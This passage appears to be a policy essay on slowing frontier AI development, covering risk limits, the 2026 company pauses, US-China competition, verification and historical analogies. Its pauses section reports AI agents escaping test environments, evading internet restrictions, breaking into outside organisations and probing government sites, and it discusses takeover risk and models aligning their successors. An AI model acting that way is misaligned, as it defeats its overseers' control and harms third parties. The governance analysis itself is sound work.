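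A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a cap on chips would miss those gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing.

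Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are similar, although the later model is far more capable. OpenAI made nearly all of that progress after pretraining, through methods such as teaching models to reason step by step. A pretraining limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have prevented almost none of it.

Developers could exploit this by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting their remaining effort into reasoning and tools. They could also leave out training data that resembled the test, so that a capable model predicted the test poorly and got a bad score. Companies usually cheat on tests in the opposite direction, by making a model look better than it is.

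Outsiders cannot easily check the scores either. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft has reported a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but it had OpenAI's permission to use the test data, and its model divides text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might need different test data and a measure that does not depend on tokens.

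According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself points out another weakness, which is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a barely visible improvement might mean a large leap in ability. Equal steps on the scale would then become more dangerous, which is a problem for a limit that is supposed to rise in stages.

Even so, the figures are useful because they show outsiders that OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again after a long flat period, which outsiders could not have learned from released models alone. Mowshowitz wants every frontier company to publish such figures, even if at first they can only be used to compare models from the same company. He adds that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative.

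### A limit on assessed risk

The fourth option from the AI Futures Project would limit danger directly, rather than through proxies such as computing power, a model's age or perplexity. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require each company to keep its average below a set maximum.

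The group prefers this option if a government can run it well, because it rewards companies for becoming safer. A company could keep working if it adopted a less efficient but safer design, but it would have to withdraw or fix any model it caught trying to align its successor to itself. A limit on computing power would not give companies that incentive.

The group illustrates the rule with a maximum of about 1% per company per month. In its example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%. Regulation reduces that chance to around 40%, a reduction the group considers achievable while staying ahead of China.

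With three companies at the limit for m months, the chance of a takeover is

1 − 0.99^(3m)

After 17 months this is about 40%. The calculation assumes that every company uses its whole allowance, that the risk is the same each month, and that companies fail independently of one another. The last assumption is doubtful, since companies use similar methods and could share a hidden fault. The calculation also leaves out dangers from developers in other countries.

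The example's 40% also depends on the dangerous period lasting only about 17 months, nearly the same as the 18 months at full speed, although the purpose of pacing is to take longer. If the period lasted three years and the companies continued to use their full allowance, the chance of a takeover would reach 66%. After about 46 months, it would pass the 75% the group assigned to full speed. The extra time should make each month safer, but a monthly limit does not guarantee that. A government would also need to limit the total risk or lower the monthly maximum over time.

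The group calls its proposed limit of 1% a month "enormously high" in one sense. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Over a month, the group's limit is about 14,000 times that, for a failure that could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone. The group proposes this limit because it believes the alternative is worse. In its example, full-speed development carries a 75% risk over 18 months, or about 2.5% per company per month. Readers who think the risk is much smaller will find the limit far too permissive. Even those who accept the group's estimate may wonder why the companies should be working on this at all.

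Assessors would also find the risks very difficult to estimate. The aviation standard draws on decades of flights and engineering tests, while nobody has observed an AI takeover. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher estimates for a company it disliked. The group concedes that compute shares are harder to abuse, because an auditor can count chips but can't prove that a risk estimate is unbiased.

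Better tools therefore take longer to set up. The group thinks the US government could order a pause now with little preparation, although some of the group's proposals may need Congress to act. A risk limit would require competent assessors, agreed methods and an official body willing to trust them. The group recommends trying out all the options before anyone needs them, starting with a published safety share of 5% to 20%.

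The group is less certain about when aggressive pacing should begin. It would start once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether starting earlier would help. Time gained later may be more valuable, because more capable AI can assist with safety research. But a government that waits for this milestone may still be debating whether AI has reached it when AI passes the next one.

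### The pauses of 2026

No law required AI developers to pace their work in 2026, but OpenAI and then Anthropic each stopped some of it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run.

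Anthropic described a narrower pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that evaded internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

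| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release, two weeks; largest planned run until 28 August | Escape and attack on Hugging Face in July | Staff and resources moved to safety |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments for several weeks | Followed break-ins during its own tests | Security and alignment |
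| OpenAI, from about 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Safety and security |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Securing the model's weights, alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse detection not good enough | Better misuse detection |

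These pauses show how fast a company can act on its own systems. In September OpenAI went from the incident to a broad pause in about five days, before most legislatures could have held a hearing. It did not need to draft a law, consult anyone or wait for a standards body. But OpenAI also decided how much to stop and when to start again. The company's account of the September pause, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports it, gives no date for when training resumed.

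Anthropic's November delay is the clearest example of pacing, because the company says no incident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had moved from the main capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior.

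At the four-month doubling rate, a capability grows by about 27% in six weeks, so the delay is small compared with the gap between AI and legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic even if society gains little from it.

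Outsiders have trouble telling a deliberate delay from a missed deadline. Hot Air quoted a social media user who accused Anthropic of falling behind schedule and presenting it as restraint. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies write such documents to avoid lawsuits, so the sentence may reflect legal caution more than Anthropic's intentions. The transfer of senior staff is better evidence that the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic would be giving up a lot just to disguise a late project. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking the company's internal schedule.

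### Objections to pacing

Slowing AI would also postpone whatever good it does. Amodei has a personal reason to take this seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, a year's delay would mean another year of deaths that better treatments might have prevented.

Advocates can reply that most of the proposed rules would let people keep using existing models, and that a requirement to serve customers would give doctors and scientists more computing power than they have now. New drugs must also go through trials, so a six-week delay in training a model need not delay a cure by six weeks. Slowing development would therefore do less harm, but it would still do some. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely should still reject a long delay, however well a government designs it.

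Some small-scale research would also continue during a pause, so people could devise better methods and wait for permission to try them on large models. Unused chips might accumulate too. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly in international agreements, which could last for years. If such an agreement collapsed, developers could apply the stored ideas and chips at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had paused. Using the chips to serve customers does not solve this, because a company could switch them back to training. The danger is smaller for a short wait after each model than for a long halt. Regulators could also reduce it by lifting a halt in stages.

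The measures are unreliable in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. If a company disguised research as customer service, it would satisfy the compute-share rule, but its models would still improve, and a capability test might reveal that. A company that trained a model to fail the test would still have to explain to an auditor what its chips had been doing. However, each additional rule gives regulators more to administer, and few people can do that work.

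Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thinks that companies with large legal teams would write the rules. An official who can stop a company's training run does have great power over that company, and could use it to reward friends. Amodei would require blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process. Legislators could reduce the danger further by choosing rules that leave little to judgment, such as a fixed wait or a compute share that applies to every frontier company, though these are also the crudest rules.

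Hot Air makes a related complaint, that the groups able to evaluate AI companies share funders, friends and a movement with Anthropic. The article is partisan and partly gossip, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public counts against the article's strongest claims. Still, a government that licensed evaluators could reasonably require them to disclose such ties. The article also repeats a critic's claim that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with 10^25 operations or more, about 1% of what the largest current models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If the claim is accurate, the law would apply to many companies well behind the frontier, although Amodei says he wants it to apply entirely or mainly to those at the frontier.

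Other critics think pacing slows AI far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Such an agreement would remove one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause, competition from authoritarian states. The other two are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief, or of how he would notice if he were wrong.

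A defender of the waiting period can answer that an agency could lengthen it, whereas Congress would have to pass a ban, and it has not passed even a modest safety bill. An existing rule might also be easier to tighten later. But this defence applies only to a waiting period set by law. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and is not willing to adopt one of 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

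## Whether anyone can slow down while rivals continue

Anthropic's refusal to adopt a longer wait on its own reflects the most common objection to pacing. A developer that slows down may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't, and governments fear the same of other countries. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this fear is a good reason to keep racing.

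In this table, A and B are two companies or two countries. The numbers are invented. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

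The table leaves out the main reason for slowing down, which is that racing might end in disaster for everybody. Suppose that whenever at least one side races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves each side with −10. If B slows down, racing is worth

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

to A. This is less than 3 once p exceeds about 7%, so A would then rather slow down with B than race ahead. If B races anyway, the disaster is equally likely whatever A does, and A still does slightly better by racing. Both slowing down and both racing are now stable outcomes, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other. John Strand, who owns a security firm, made this point in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

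A's choice may also change the risk. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, A would do better to slow down even while B raced, because its expected result would be −2 instead of −2.3. Häggström advises a worried company to slow down whatever its rivals do, which makes sense under these conditions.

But the two sides may disagree about the risk. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would put p near zero, which brings back the original table. If A believed the risk was 20% and B believed it was 2%, B would race even if A had already slowed down. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint more than another promise would.

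Verification helps even when both sides think the risk is small. Suppose the numbers in the original table are monthly results, the agreement is meant to last a year, and A resumes racing as soon as it catches B cheating. B gets 4d + (12 − d) if it cheats for d months before being caught, compared with 36 if it complies. B therefore comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for more than eight months. This assumes that a cheater's advantage disappears when the other side resumes racing. If AI progress were accelerating, two undetected months might give B a permanent lead, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much sooner.

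### What the companies did after September

Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei called for a slowdown. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after his essay. By late November the company had also released Claude Fable 5.2, which *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) describes as the leading public model on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. Anthropic first announced on 30 November that it was holding back new frontier models.

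OpenAI held back more in the weeks after Altman endorsed pacing. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused much of its work on its most capable models, though both decisions followed problems with its own systems. ABC News reported that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until at least 2027 while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

Anthropic's releases do not prove that the company was insincere. It had almost certainly finished training Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared, and a company that wants everyone to slow down may still compete until they do. But each release gave rivals a reason to release something better, whatever Anthropic intended.

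In the game, the companies could escape the race by agreeing on a joint limit. American competition law makes this difficult because rivals that agree to produce less look like a cartel, though each company remains free to slow down on its own. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that companies can probably share information about attacks, model flaws and defenses, much as they already share computer security warnings. It describes talks about release dates, training spending or the pace of development as riskier, because companies normally compete on these.

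Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety and said the company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

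Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained his "moat-digging" remark at Georgetown University in September. Speaking for himself, he said regulation would keep new competitors out, and an antitrust exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who similarly objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. In August, Ferguson had pointed to near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Supporters of pacing see those releases as a sign of the race they want to slow.

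Ferguson has good reason to distrust a private agreement in which the leading companies decide how fast everyone develops AI and nobody else can check their motives. His objection is weaker against a waiting period set by law, because companies that obey a law haven't made a deal with their competitors. A legal waiting period could still burden smaller companies, so legislators would need to limit it to frontier AI.

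A quicker option than a new law is for a company to describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to sue. During the Covid pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer such requests within seven days if they concerned public health. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, which could still sue.

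Embedded evaluators could help with both trust and competition law. An evaluator working inside two companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its promise, without revealing the other's plans or methods. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to widen METR's assignment for it to do this.

### How much of its lead the United States might lose

Even if American companies slowed down together, Chinese ones might not. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese companies. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, which strengthens the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China.

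The analysis begins with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from each model's public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the analysis adds about two months to its estimate of their lead.

Part of China's progress depends on following American companies. The best-known method is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

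ChinaTalk compares China's position to that of a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can distill American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy training data for much less than American companies paid a few months earlier. Spies may also steal secrets.

To estimate how much following helps Chinese companies catch up, the analysis uses work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of following together close somewhat more.

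These figures give a rough idea of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months. If American companies halved the computing power they used for research, their underlying lead would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese developers still made up half of the underlying lead by following, the actual lead would drop from about six and a half months to about five. If following still saved them a full 6.5 months, the actual lead would be just over three. A sixteenfold cut would eliminate the computing advantage altogether. The AI Futures Project's example of compute shares, which leaves 5% for improving models, could come close to a cut that large, depending on how much computing power the companies now use for research.

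If American companies instead kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get it six months later and have less to learn from in the meantime. ChinaTalk expects the real gap between the two to stay about the same or even widen. But delaying releases would not slow development itself, because the companies would keep improving their models internally.

Chinese developers appear to depend on American models most when building coding agents. Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning, but users can see the edits it makes and the tests it runs. A Chinese developer can train a model on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. AI research is largely software work, so slower American progress might also slow China in an area that matters for recursive self-improvement.

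### Why the lead might still disappear

The argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to follow American ones, which American companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would no longer hold China back in the same way. The United States would start further ahead and then lose ground to a rival that relied mostly on its own research.

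Some Chinese developers want to become independent anyway. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI division from distilling outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was fear of the White House, and another was that a company copying Claude can catch up but will struggle to overtake it. China has plenty of talent for this, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin.

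In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Thorbecke (2026) doubts that a few American companies can contain knowledge when engineers around the world have reasons to learn from it. She also cites a researcher who thinks people exaggerate how much of the Chinese grey market in Claude accounts serves systematic distillation. If distillation matters less than ChinaTalk assumes, slower American progress would slow China less.

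Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how closely Chinese developers trail American ones. In June a co-founder of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, predicted a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* described American developers as a little afraid, after months in which they had been pulling ahead. But by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though a change in the index's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware reported estimates that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States had restricted chip rentals in Asia and companies were blocking distillation.

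I think the biggest problem is that America's lead over China is shorter than the delay safety researchers want. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could keep learning from the existing ones and might match them in about half a year. They would then be in front, though they would advance more slowly with nobody to follow. ChinaTalk's analysis supports a moderate slowdown much better than a long halt.

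80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A lead of months would matter most during an intelligence explosion, because if a country slowed just before one, its rival might get there first. But the possibility of an intelligence explosion also makes racing more dangerous, so whether a country should accept the risk of losing depends on how likely a disaster is if it wins.

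### Beijing's response and the dialogue

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

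The essay gave Beijing some reason for suspicion, since it also said that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Anthropic wants tighter controls on China's access to chips, and it wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028. Such a lead would give American companies more time to slow down, but it is an unattractive offer to China, which would have to stay behind.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. Beijing plans extensive regulation but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change China's policy of releasing models openly, though the government might then close itself off instead of sharing what happened.

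On 25 September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the talks to take place by November. Beijing's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also described a channel and a November round of talks.

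In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not commit either country to slowing AI down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel between the two countries or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

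Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two presidents were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

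A working incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Congress has not passed such a requirement. Washington might therefore learn of an escaped agent too late to warn Beijing, as Australia's government learned late about the breach of its health portal.

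Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The dialogue has started to touch on testing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

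### What inspectors would have to see

A limit on the pace of AI development would need a way to catch cheating, and inspectors would have to examine chips, data centres and the computations the chips run.

Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Smaller ones are easier to hide. An advanced AI chip and its cooling use somewhat more than a kilowatt, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would need roughly as much power as a large factory.

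Few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could trace many of them through sales records and then count them on site. This would work less well as China produces more of its own chips, because American inspectors would depend on Chinese production records. Inspectors who locate a chip also may not know who is using it, because its computing power can be rented out.

The hardest task for inspectors is finding out what the chips are doing. A company can switch a data centre from serving customers to training a model without building anything. Inspectors could once have looked for thousands of chips exchanging data in sync, which is typical of pretraining. But according to the Hindustan Times, American developers now use more than half their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. Models generate answers for much of this kind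 of training, so from outside it can look like serving customers.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, and that the developer keep a log of its training. Inspectors could take a sample of chips, compare their records with the log, and rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched. They would also need to track chip sales, because a developer could otherwise cheat by using chips the inspectors didn't know about.

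Each country would worry that such inspections would expose its models and methods. They might address this by rerunning the training on sealed machines that both sides have examined and that output only whether the rule was kept. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They found that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheaters.

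The times in this table are rough estimates, because no two governments have tried such a system.

| What inspectors check | How | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Now |
| Number of chips | Sales records, counts on site | Within months if both governments cooperate; harder for undeclared chips |
| Type of work | Sealed monitors attached to existing machines | Perhaps one to three years |
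| Details of a training run | Records from the chips, reruns on sealed machines | Several years if it needs new chips |
| Use of a model in AI research | Company records, staff interviews, embedded evaluators | Now in a cooperative company; doubtful between rival states |

An agreement between the United States and China not to build data centres above a certain size could begin soon, because construction takes many months and is hard to hide, but it would do little about the chips both countries already have. A waiting period on using new models for research could start at once inside the United States. American inspectors would have little chance of confirming that China was observing one too, because they would have to know what thousands of engineers were asking their models to do.

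If workload monitors took two years to develop, that would be more than three times the current American lead. The two governments could start building and testing them before agreeing on a limit, since monitors that commit neither side to slowing down are easier to accept than a treaty.

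## How earlier fast-moving technologies were governed

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for eight years over inspections for a nuclear test ban. Regulators have acted much faster in other fields. American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash in 2019, and stock exchanges began using automatic trading pauses for individual stocks five weeks after the flash crash of May 2010.

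In the table below, a rule counts as binding if someone who breaks it could lose money, a licence or public funding. Control counts as effective once the dangerous activity has stopped or is running within limits that work. Deciding whether control is effective is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | First warning | First binding rule | Effective control | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
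| Atomic energy inside the US | Scientists, 1944–45 | August 1946 | January 1947 | Government already owned the technology |
| Nuclear tests | Fallout from a Pacific test, March 1954 | October 1963 | 1963, above ground and for three countries | Dispute over inspections; Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Niels Bohr, 1944 | March 1970 | Partial | Superpowers came to want the same thing |
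| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | June 1976 | July 1974, by voluntary moratorium | Scientists' own restraint, then grant conditions |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | June 1974 | 1978 for American aerosols; January 1989 worldwide | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Evidence and substitutes |
| Automated trading | May 2010 | June 2010 | April 2013 | Powers regulators already had |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2018 | March 2019 | A second crash |
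| Gain-of-function research | Late 2011 | October 2014 | Disputed | Laboratory accidents; control of grants |
| Social media | 2010s, disputed | 2017, in Germany | Not yet | No agreement on the harm |

The measured response time depends heavily on the starting date. Many people blamed computerised selling for the stock market crash of October 1987. If that crash was the first warning about automated trading, the 2010 brake took 22 years to arrive rather than five weeks.

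### Nuclear weapons

Congress decided who would control atomic energy in the United States within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill on 20 December 1945. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, the House passed it on 20 July, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, thought the bill's security provisions were weak and wanted the army to keep the weapons. Congress instead gave control to a civilian commission with five full-time members. The government already had a monopoly on atomic research, so no company had to give up a business.

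Agreement with other countries was much harder, although a few people pushed for it early. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in mid-1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, and the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners despite the warning.

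In March 1946 a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the State Department a plan for international control of atomic energy. They did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Its plants would be spread among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

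Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules could not use a Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at a later stage, so it could back out early without giving up much. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first destroy all their bombs, within three months, and that the veto stay. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

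Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed for any one of several reasons, and that by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will take the same view of any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead.

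Neither country slowed its weapons programme during the talks. Together they had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, so the number doubled about every 16 months.

The talks on nuclear tests, which began in May 1955, show how much damage a dispute over inspections can do. Each side wanted to be sure the other was not testing underground, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and might discover it had far fewer usable weapons than it claimed. Both sides stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, then set off 31 nuclear explosions in three months, including the largest in history.

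According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to try again to negotiate a test ban. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, and they reached agreement in 12 days. The treaty took effect that October.

The narrower treaty cut radioactive fallout, which had turned up in American wheat and milk, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and went on building weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. An AI treaty that covered only what satellites can see might be agreed as quickly, but it might also leave out as much.

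The United Nations General Assembly first formally discussed how to stop that spread in 1959. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, by which time France and China had tested bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists 191 parties. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Such limited spread is a real achievement, but the treaty took effect 26 years after Bohr's warning.

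### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. At a conference in June 1973 some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

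About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could restart. They decided that low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

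The public had little part in this until Harvard planned a new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, most of whom had no scientific training, to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council adopted rules along those lines in February 1977. Seven months was enough time for ordinary citizens to master the subject, and the experiments they were discussing were paused while they did so.

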